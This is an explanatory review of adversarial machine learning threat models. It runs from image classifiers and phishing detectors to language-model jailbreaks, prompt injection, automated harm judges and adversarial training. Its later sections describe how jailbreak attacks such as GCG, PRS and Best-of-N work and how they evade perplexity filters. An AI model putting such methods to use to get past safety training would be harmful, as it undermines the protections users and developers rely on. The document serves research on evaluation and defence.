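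Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that someone would want to attack and could attack only with changes people can't see. They found no compelling case. Subtlety can help an attacker, for instance by delaying detection or making the attack easier to deny. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can still try a visible one or start from a different image.

It also matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If attackers must choose a method first, the defender can collect examples of their attacks and train on them. Under the usual rules, the defender moves first and has to withstand every method anyone invents later. Spam filtering is a repeated game in which both sides keep adapting, so a filter that catches this month's spam can be useful even if a worst-case attack would defeat it.

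### Stop signs and image spam

Researchers often justify work on defences by describing an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. Both methods work in any light and from any angle, and require no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs. A defence that helps the classifier resist tiny changes but makes it recognise fewer ordinary signs might make the car less safe.

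Carlini and colleagues also doubt this scenario, because few people would gain financially from harming self-driving cars. The comparison of effort is most convincing for an attack on a single junction. If an attacker can send the same altered file to thousands of filters, the effort of making it may be worthwhile, and simple physical vandalism is no longer an alternative.

Spammers already send advertisements as pictures, which they design from scratch to get past automatic filters. There is no original image to measure a distance from, so no norm or epsilon describes what the spammer may do. Malware authors have similar freedom because they can rewrite a program in any way that keeps it working. Many already encrypt the harmful part and randomize the code that decrypts it. Two of the defence papers, however, assumed that malware authors would change only a few features of a randomly chosen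 malicious program.

Other scenarios fail because people check the result. A driver could alter a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but the misreading might only send the photo to a human reviewer. A clear spray that overexposes the plate in photographs would defeat the reviewer too. Gilmer and colleagues prefer research that starts from observed behaviour. Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, for example, noticed that spammers misspelled words that filters look for, so they built a filter that could handle the misspellings.

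### Submitting unaltered images

An attacker can also submit unchanged images until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. It works against any model with a test error above zero, and better against defences that lower clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD had 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the ordinary version. An attacker who submits random test images would need about 8 attempts on average to find an error in the robust network and about 21 in the ordinary one.

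Robust accuracy also counts these errors, but it measures how often an attacker succeeds with an image they are given, whereas an attacker who can choose the image needs only one that works.

Users of "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog, carried out something close to this attack for fun. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for the users' successes, which included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. The users had no access to the model and presumably no special expertise.

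The paper concludes that researchers should assume a defence makes a system less secure if it increases test error. Goodfellow, one of its five authors, disagreed in a section under his own name. He argued that a benchmark's test set may not resemble the conditions a deployed model faces, and that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, easy to repeat and common to many models. FGSM fools most undefended models very reliably, even though it produces only one altered image for each original and its errors therefore occupy no volume in the space of possible images.

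Goodfellow suggested weighing the two kinds of error by how often attackers are likely to appear. If a share p of inputs comes from attackers, then

overall error = (1 − p) × clean error + p × error under attack

On CIFAR-10, the robust network misclassifies 12.7% of clean images and 54.2% of attacked ones. Suppose the ordinary network misclassifies 4.8% of clean images and all attacked ones. The robust network then has the lower overall error if attackers supply more than about 15% of the inputs.

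The paper includes a graph of this kind for three ImageNet models. On it, adversarial logit pairing is preferable to an undefended network once attacks make up at least 7.1% of inputs. That threshold is based on a ten-step attack. Under the much longer attack that Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye ran, the defence kept almost no accuracy, so the threshold would be far higher. The threshold also applies only if attackers stay inside the ball used in the test.

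Which side is right depends on whether the attacker is free to choose the picture. Someone who wants to get any objectionable picture onto a website can try many and keep the one that passes, so ordinary test error matters a great deal. The ease of altering a given image matters more when the attacker needs to upload one particular picture.

### Changing the background of a digit

Gilmer and colleagues then tested a defence against an attacker who only has to preserve the content of an image. They used the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, which nobody had broken within that budget. They counted a pixel as part of the digit if it was within two horizontal or vertical steps of a pixel brighter than 0.7. The attack could change all other pixels by any amount.

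The digits stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A simpler attack drew a line across the image in a random direction. It used no information about the network or its training data, and it found an error after a median of six queries.

Neither result contradicts the claim at 0.3, and Gilmer and colleagues had expected the network to fail. They give results only for the robust network, so the test doesn't show whether L-infinity training helped or harmed it. A larger epsilon would not solve the problem, because the background changes are so big in every norm that a ball large enough to include them would also contain images of other digits.

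Six queries may still be too many for some attackers. A social media site might ban a user after the first attempt to upload a forbidden picture, so a weak classifier can be useful when failed attempts have consequences. Defenders can also add protection outside the classifier. A voice assistant could announce every command it receives, which would alert the owner to a hidden one.

Gilmer and colleagues suggest a practical alternative to the norm ball, which is to collect several families of changes that preserve content, train on some and test on the others. Kang and colleagues later built ImageNet-UA on a similar principle. This kind of test avoids the worst-case search that has made many robustness figures wrong. It is also easier to pass than a worst-case test, because it doesn't cover changes outside the families, which a determined attacker can look for.

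### Is robustness inside the ball necessary?

Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, Mądry and Kurakin, accept much of this criticism in their 2019 guide. They call the Lp threat model "highly limited" and agree that it doesn't perfectly match real threats. But they argue that a model that fails against Lp-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too. If so, Lp robustness is necessary but not sufficient for realistic robustness.

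Some attackers know the model, start from the same images and may submit any digital file with the same content. Very small pixel changes preserve the content, so these attackers can use any image in a small enough ball around the original. If the model fails there, it also fails against them.

The argument is weaker for attackers who can't control every pixel. In a talk on attacks against road-sign classifiers, Hammel showed a small perturbation that made a model classify a 50 speed limit sign as a stop sign with 97.6% confidence. The model correctly classified a smartphone photo of the altered image with 99.9% confidence. Hammel concluded that such perturbations need an exact digital copy and white-box access, and recommended larger stickers for attacks on real signs. Stickers would fall well outside the usual L-infinity ball, so a failure inside the ball doesn't prove that a sticker attack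 will succeed, although the same model may well be vulnerable to both kinds of attack.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concerns software that looks for intrusions in network traffic. The software's inputs are traffic measurements rather than pixels. These measurements are closely related and subject to constraints, so an attacker can't adjust each one independently. Some points in a norm ball may match no possible traffic, and an attacker can't exploit an error at such a point. Outsiders also have no access to the model's gradients, and the systems aren't meant to answer their queries. The paper regards small random changes, made without any knowledge of the model, as the more practical attack.

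An attacker's knowledge of the model also matters for image classifiers. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues did much better against adversarial images generated using a different network than against an attacker with full access to it (a white-box attack). A model that fails a white-box test may therefore still resist attackers who lack that access.

One reply is that attackers can often manage without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses an attack that follows gradients to decide which parts of a file to change. The paper suggests that someone without gradients could try random changes and keep the best, similar to fuzzing, a common way of testing software. The attack would be slower but still possible. The paper assumes that such attackers would follow a similar strategy and doesn't report observing any.

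A classifier that accepts digital files from people who know how it works must therefore be robust inside a small norm ball. For a camera, a network monitor or a model hidden from attackers, a lack of such robustness is a reasonable warning sign, but the robustness is not logically required. Ordinary image networks fail on nearly every image at the usual perturbation budgets, so if the requirement applied everywhere, capable attackers could defeat almost any undefended image classifier in use.

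### What security teams have seen

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for such attackers. The idea came from a July 2022 seminar where people from industry repeatedly said that real attackers guess. The team included researchers from Meta, the security company Norton and two universities.

Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no incident that came from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, which human experts had to review. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that "have been known for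 decades".

*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes 100 of the pages that got past this detector. Some had blurry logos or added background patterns. A blurry logo could also result from careless copying, so the pages don't always show whether their makers meant to evade the detector.

The team also described how Facebook detects spam with four layers of defence. The upper layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including attempts to learn about the system by sending it many queries, and not all of them use machine learning. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The sender gets a delayed answer that reflects several layers at once. An attacker in this position has no gradient to follow and may not know that a model was involved. The account doesn't report how often attackers succeed.

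In a 2021 contest, skilled competitors had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on an attack algorithm. Apruzzese and colleagues infer that counting queries alone underestimates the effort an attack takes, because saving queries can take a lot of time.

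Research papers rarely measure the money and labour an attack requires. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 1,549 papers that the four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021, and found 88 on attacks against machine learning. Only three of these gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's labour.

Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a defence can be worthwhile even if it works only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. The 2019 guide sees no justification for testing against attackers who are unaware of a defence, but it addresses a different question. A company can reasonably buy a filter that stops most of this year's spam, while a researcher who claims that no change within 8/255 will fool a model has to test that claim against the best attack available. Carlini and colleagues make a similar distinction when they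 say that a paper about protecting a particular spam detector needs a very different evaluation from one about the worst case.

### What people notice on a phishing page

Phishing pages have to fool people as well as software. Yuan and colleagues tested this on 470 people in two equal groups. Each person judged from screenshots whether 15 pages were legitimate. The first group saw legitimate pages and ordinary phishing pages. The second saw legitimate pages, phishing pages the researchers had altered to get past their own detector, and some of the pages that had evaded the commercial detector.

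The researchers altered phishing pages by adding small images at the bottom, inserting typing errors, making the password visible as the user typed it, or changing the background. Three of these four changes fooled people about as often as unaltered phishing pages did. People were significantly more likely to notice the typing errors, although they tended to overlook larger visual changes such as a new background. Participants also recognised the phishing pages that had evaded the commercial detector more often than they recognised ordinary ones.

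An Lp norm would rank a typing error on a phishing page as a smaller change than a new background because it alters fewer pixels, but this is the wrong order for judging whether the page will fool a victim. The victim never sees the unaltered page, so the deception depends on how closely the altered page resembles that of the bank or shop it imitates. A norm ball around the unaltered phishing page doesn't measure that resemblance.

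The participants knew the study was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than people just checking their email. The experiment may therefore overstate how often people would notice these alterations.

### How much access outsiders have

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) measured attackers' opportunities by surveying 271 people who work with AI in industry. They recruited respondents through personal contacts, social media and professional groups. Between April and July 2023, they used an anonymous questionnaire to ask each respondent what outsiders could see or change in one of the respondent's projects.

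Only 4.1%, or about 11 people, described a system in which outsiders had access to both the model and its inputs, as a white-box attack requires. Another 34.6% described systems that would allow an attack without access to the model. These figures measure where an attack would be possible, not how many took place.

The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could submit, and 19.1% of participants did not answer. Grosse and colleagues compared the answers with the number of queries that 11 published black-box attacks needed.

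| Queries | Participants whose systems allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers concentrate on a query range that is rare in practice, and they call for attacks that need fewer than 100 queries. The mismatch is smaller than this suggests, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on any system that allows more. By these figures, such an attack could run on about 24% of the systems, compared with about 29% for one that needs only 100. The larger gain would come from attacks that need far fewer than 100 queries, which might also reach the 15.5% of systems with the strictest limits. Carlini and colleagues expect that a full test at 8/255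 by queries alone could take more than 100,000 queries, which only about one system in six would allow.

The 4.1% figure may understate how much attackers know. Of the participants, 48.1% adapt models that someone else built. If the original model is public, an attacker can prepare images that fool it and may also fool the adapted version. Grosse and colleagues call for more research on such transfer, especially when the attacker knows neither the model nor its training data.

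More than half of the survey's participants worked with between 10 and 1,000 input values, fewer than the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. This matters because the effects of tiny changes add up over many inputs. With the same average weight and the same limit on the change to each input, tiny changes can shift a linear score only about a thirtieth as far with 100 inputs as with a CIFAR-10 image. The convention may therefore exaggerate the danger of tiny changes to systems with few inputs, though attackers may be able to make much larger changes to those systems.

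Most participants came from Europe or North America, and some of their projects were not yet in use. Participants reported only the access they knew about, and an attacker who steals a model or finds an unprotected server has more access than that.

### What a missing record can show

Evasion is well documented. Spammers, phishers and people who upload pirated films all do it, and Grosse and colleagues note that practitioners in an earlier survey had reported cases. However, there is no confirmed attack by someone who used gradients to find a small change to an input. The 2026 paper on network intrusion still reports no concrete evidence of one in its field, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this rather than on a new search.

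The searches could easily have missed such attacks. An incident database contains only what someone noticed and reported. If an attacker changes a picture invisibly, the system's owner sees at most what looks like an ordinary mistake. The phishing data consists of pages the detector was uncertain about, but a good gradient attack can make a model confidently wrong, and the data would not include those pages.

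The absence of recorded attacks is good evidence against widespread use, provided that investigators catch at least a small share of cases, but it can't rule out occasional use by careful attackers. If one successful attack in 1,000 ends up in a public record, there is a 61% chance that 500 successful attacks would leave no record at all, while 10,000 would almost certainly leave at least one. Nobody knows what share of attacks is really caught. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how likely they were to notice an attack, but the answers were so evenly scattered around the middle of the scale that the team could not use them.

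Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this limit despite their paper's title. They say real attackers may compute gradients but nobody can prove it yet, and they call for forensic methods that could detect it.

Even a complete record would cover attackers' behavior only under present conditions. Attackers use blurry logos because they work, but if defenders blocked such simple methods, computing gradients might become worth the effort. This is a reason to study stronger attacks in advance, though it doesn't show that those attacks would be small changes in an Lp norm. The record matters even less for the other purposes Carlini and colleagues give for robustness research: finding rare failures that random testing would miss and comparing machines with people. Neither purpose requires an attacker to exist, but testers still need some other argument for their choice of norm and budget.

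## Language models, which have no agreed perturbation limit

An attacker who wants a chat assistant to explain how to commit a crime can type anything, without having to stay close to an original message. The thief with the stolen phone in the list by Gilmer and colleagues has the same freedom. A jailbreak is a message that makes a language model produce content that its safety training should prevent. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer.

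In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the problems in research on attacks against large language models (LLMs) are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those in earlier work on images. They warn that another decade of research may produce little meaningful progress. The team includes Carlini and Tramèr, who had re-tested many image defences.

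### Failures that depend on the input

If an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" has not failed. A test must therefore ensure that the altered picture still shows a cat, and the norm ball was an approximate way to do this. A harmful answer from a language model, however, is a failure whatever the input was, whether the attacker changed three words of a message or wrote ten new pages. Rando and colleagues conclude that no bound on the input has the same meaning for jailbreaks as the norm ball has for images.

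Unlike an image attacker, a text attacker with no perturbation limit doesn't automatically win, because a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero against any message. Defenders can therefore meaningfully claim robustness to jailbreaks without limiting the attacker, but they also need to report a measure of usefulness to rule out models that refuse everything.

Some threat models also let the attacker retrain the model. With a language model, the attacker may want dangerous information that the model has learned, so some researchers try to build models that do not output it even after retraining. Allowing retraining would be pointless for an image classifier, since the attacker could train it to give wrong answers. Rando and colleagues add that not every harmful output shows a weakness. If a user supplies harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the user learns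 nothing new. Researchers have no agreed rule for excluding such cases.

### Searching, defending and comparing

PGD works on images because an attacker can change a pixel slightly and compute whether the loss rises. Text changes in whole words or pieces of words, and no formula measures harm, so automated attacks optimize a substitute goal that a program can compute. Success at that goal doesn't ensure a harmful answer. Automated attacks found worse cases than people did for images, but Rando and colleagues report that human experts still outperform automated methods on language models. A low success rate under a standard set of automated attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety.

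Defences such as certificates and adversarial training also depend on a known set of permitted changes, which language models lack. Developers instead train against attacks they have already seen, or add filters, and nobody can state exactly which inputs these defences cover.

A threat model can be precise without specifying a distance. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define one for jailbreaks with three parts: the criteria for a successful attack, the distribution of harmful requests, and the conditions, such as the attacker's resources and information. Two success rates are comparable only if they are valid measurements of comparable quantities. For example, if an attack has a 1% chance of success on each independent try and gets 100 tries per request, it will succeed at least once on about 63% of requests. A reader who saw only the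 two rates might think they came from different attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such mistakes to comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

### Objections to the pessimistic view

Rando and colleagues discuss several opposing views, including the view that researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real ones. Researchers could have set limits for text, such as a fixed number of added words, but chose to study attackers who can write anything. Gilmer and colleagues had asked for more realistic attackers of this kind in 2018.

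Rando and colleagues accept that it is useful to show that a real system can produce harmful content, even if nobody can define "harmful" exactly. But they think research aimed at scientific understanding should study narrow, formal problems, as the norm ball once allowed, and that researchers should state which purpose a paper serves. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) makes a similar proposal and also calls for shared leaderboards.

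Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image classification errors. A classifier must recognise guacamole without ever calling a cat guacamole, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that the same dangerous information can take many forms, which makes it hard to define what the model must never produce or to test whether it does.

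Companies may also reduce the risk enough by combining several protections and keeping the details secret. Rando and colleagues agree that this protects users, but it prevents outsiders from testing the system rigorously. Outsiders have the same difficulty testing Facebook's layered spam filters.

Rando and colleagues see little progress against the strongest attacks, though they think newer models may be harder to break with ordinary attempts. Their paper's title claims more than their evidence supports, because they show that researchers can't measure progress well, which leaves open how much there has been. They also describe robustness within a norm ball as largely unsolved after a decade, so agreeing on a perturbation limit doesn't guarantee a solution, though it did let researchers measure the improvement on CIFAR-10.

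### Automated judges

A program counts misclassifications by comparing the classifier's outputs with stored labels. A language model's output can be any text, so researchers usually use another language model, called the judge, to classify it as harmful or not.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests how well such judges work during attacks. The team took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and applied five methods, one of which was to ask the question unaltered, to four open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. People rated 6,642 of the answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The team rated 2,370 of these and paid outside workers to rate the rest. In a check of 90 outside ratings, the team and the workers agreed on "harmful" or "harmless" 95% of the time.

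The team compared four judges with the human ratings on 2,746 answers, half of them harmful. Accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. The judge supplied with HarmBench was right on only 45% of one model's answers to unaltered requests, and 58% of another's. Changing the score at which an answer counts as harmful didn't solve the problem. Combining judges didn't either, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

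These figures don't describe judges in general. The team gave people only answers that a separate judge, StrongREJECT, had already marked as harmful, so most of the easy refusals were missing. People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 as harmful, or about 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way round.)

In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) found much better results for the same HarmBench judge, which was 92% accurate on a different sample of 2,000 labelled answers from four models. The two studies used different models and somewhat different definitions of harm, but the sampling alone could explain much of the gap. A judge that correctly classifies 900 obvious refusals and guesses at random on 100 doubtful answers would be about 95% accurate overall but only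 50% accurate on the doubtful ones.

A judge that is 92% accurate can still distort an attack's success rate. In the study by Boreiko and colleagues, the HarmBench judge flagged 4% of harmless answers as harmful. If an attack generates 100 harmless answers to a request and the judge's errors are independent, the judge has a 98% chance of flagging at least one, and the usual rule then counts the attack as a success. One of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N, generates up to 10,000 answers per request and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful. It appeared to be the most successful attack in one comparison, but came last after the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged answers that people also considered harmful.

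This correction removes false alarms but can't add back harmful answers that the first judge missed, because nobody labelled those. For images, accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robustness, as long as the attacked images are valid. But a judge of language model answers can err in both directions, so a measured success rate is not a reliable upper or lower bound on a model's vulnerability.

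The team also selected 41 requests on which the judges were more accurate, which raised average accuracy from 57% or 53% (the paper gives both) to 70%. The selection was based on the judges' accuracy on the same labels, so 70% may be optimistic. The choice of judge still matters with newer judges. On *MultiBreak* (2026), a test that uses multi-turn conversations, two recent judges gave success rates about 30% apart for each of two models.

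### Which problems come from losing the ball

The move from image classifiers to chat assistants changed several things at once, but some cases let us examine them separately. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that an assistant reads, such as a web page, to make it take an unauthorized action. Nothing limits the text, but if the goal is to send an email, a program can check whether the assistant sent it, so researchers can count successes without a judge. However, they can't tell how close their attacks come to the worst case, because without a defined set of inputs there is no certificate to compare the results with.

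In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Of the six research areas that Rando and colleagues examine, it is the only one in which they see no difficulty in bounding the attacker. Membership inference still became harder with language models, because training data contains many near-copies of the same text and developers rarely publish it.

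Closed models cause a further problem because a company can change them without telling anyone, making earlier results impossible to repeat. A closed image classifier would have the same problem, even if everyone agreed on a perturbation limit of 8/255. Undisclosed changes also can't explain the unreliable judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which used only models that anyone can download. The lack of an agreed perturbation limit mainly prevents proofs and standard worst-case searches, while open-ended answers make it hard to count successes.

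### A ball around each word

A language model converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, its embedding. Nobody can change a word by 1%, but a program can change its embedding by 1%. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used this to apply the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues to text. For a request with n tokens, the attack may add a change dᵢ to each embedding, provided that

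‖dᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every i from 1 to n

Each token has its own L2 ball. During training, a ten-step gradient attack searches within these balls for changes that make a harmful answer more likely, and the model learns to refuse anyway. Computing one such attack takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for an earlier method that trained against attacks made of real text.

The team then tested the models on 40 harmful requests, using automated attacks that change the text itself. CAT and CAPO are two versions of the training, and all figures are percentages.

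| Model and training | GCG attack success | AutoDAN attack success | PAIR attack success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 97.5 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 65 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Gemma-2B, original | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 100 |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 |
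| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 100 |

Training on perturbations inside the balls clearly helped against some text attacks, though each request changes the measured success rate by 2.5 percentage points and an automated judge decided which attacks succeeded. Protection against PAIR ranged from complete to none. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but their p-value corresponds to only about four data points.

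The balls don't describe what a user can do. Most points in them match no real text, and none represents a message with an extra word, because the number of tokens stays fixed. Any resistance to text attacks therefore has to carry over from training on perturbations within the balls, as resistance to rotations would have to carry over from L-infinity training. Xhonneux and colleagues set the radius relative to the average size of a model's embeddings. Their main text gives values from 0.05 to 0.1, though an appendix lists 0.3 for two models. They treat the radius as a setting to tune for robustness and usefulness, not as an estimate of what an attacker would do.

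Some attackers can change embeddings directly. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that this takes full access to the model, which anyone has if the developer publishes it, whereas users of an online service usually have to send text. An attacker with full access has no reason to stay inside the norm balls, and an embedding attack without a limit broke every model that Xhonneux and colleagues tested. The limit they set on embedding changes is useful for training, but a robustness claim within it would cover hardly any real attackers.

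Researchers still use embedding attacks in adversarial training. *MixAT* (2025) combines them with text attacks, and *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) limits perturbations to a fixed radius around each embedding.

### A limit on improbable text

Boreiko and colleagues limit how unusual a message may be, which requires no original to compare it with. They counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in a collection of about a trillion tokens from web pages, books, code and other sources. The probability of a token after the one before it is roughly the number of times the pair occurs divided by the number of times the first token occurs. For eight tokens in a row, which form seven pairs, the score is

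perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p₇)^(1/7)

A message is within the limit if every run of eight tokens has a perplexity below 38,276, a threshold that 99.9% of ordinary text passes. If every pair in a run has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the perplexity is 1,000. If one of those pairs has a probability of 1 in 10 billion, the perplexity rises to 10,000. The limit therefore allows one very rare pair among common ones, but usually excludes a run of gibberish.

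At first this filter seemed to stop the two strongest attacks almost completely. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted five attacks to the limit and tested them on 300 requests and ten models. The average success rate fell from 89% to 82% for PRS, the strongest attack, and from 28% to 24% for GCG. Both still did better than the three attacks that already produced fairly natural text, which averaged between 10% and 19%. Without a shared limit, researchers might have dismissed PRS and GCG as impractical because the original versions produced such strange text.

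A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also rejects more ordinary messages. In a test with 50 requests, with the threshold set so that 95% of normal text passes, PRS attacks had difficulty exceeding a 25% success rate on the most resistant Llama model.

A perplexity limit has an advantage over a norm ball for images because a company can enforce it, by checking every message before passing it to the model. A company running an image classifier can't check whether someone has changed a picture by more than 8/255, because it doesn't have the original.

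The limit is based on how closely a message resembles a mostly English collection of text. When Boreiko and colleagues translated the HarmBench requests, the filter rejected 0.3% of them in English, 29% in German, 37.7% in French and 68.7% in Finnish, but none in Chinese or Korean. They call the rates for simpler languages "relatively low", but a service that rejected more than a quarter of such messages in German would be of little use to German speakers. The limit also ignores meaning, so a harmful request in plain English passes easily. The threat model covers a single message and answer, not longer conversations.

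Boreiko and colleagues include computation in their threat model and report how much each attack uses, but their formal definition of a jailbreak limits only the permitted text, not the computation. One of their comparisons shows why the two limits should be treated separately. When they replaced the word-pair filter with one that uses the language model's own probabilities, PRS still succeeded on 62% of 50 requests but needed about four and a half times as much computation. Under a tight computation limit, the second filter could have looked much safer, even though an attacker able to use the extra computation would succeed just as often.

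The team credits the norm ball, as an accepted threat model, with significant progress in image research, but says it also "stymied" work on limits based on properties of the input itself, such as perplexity. They offer no separate evidence for either effect.

### Pixel balls in vision-language models

A norm ball can still limit changes to the picture in models that take both pictures and text. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) uses L-infinity budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 for CLIP, a network that matches pictures with descriptions. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) uses 4/255 and 8/255 for LLaVA, an assistant that answers questions about pictures. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also tests LLaVA at 8/255.

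CLIP without robust training averaged 61.4% accuracy on eight unaltered image datasets, but a 100-step PGD attack at 4/255 reduced its accuracy to 0% on all of them. The defence in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* scored 68.93% on pet images at the same budget under "AutoAttack", but that test used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks. Robustness within the norm ball doesn't ensure robustness to other changes here either. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that a robust version of CLIP did worse than the ordinary one in most tests with natural variation.

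A limit on pixel changes suits these tests because the right caption or answer depends on what the picture shows. Someone who uploads a picture to make the assistant write harmful text can use any picture, so a claim that the assistant resists changes of up to 8/255 covers only a small part of what that person can try.
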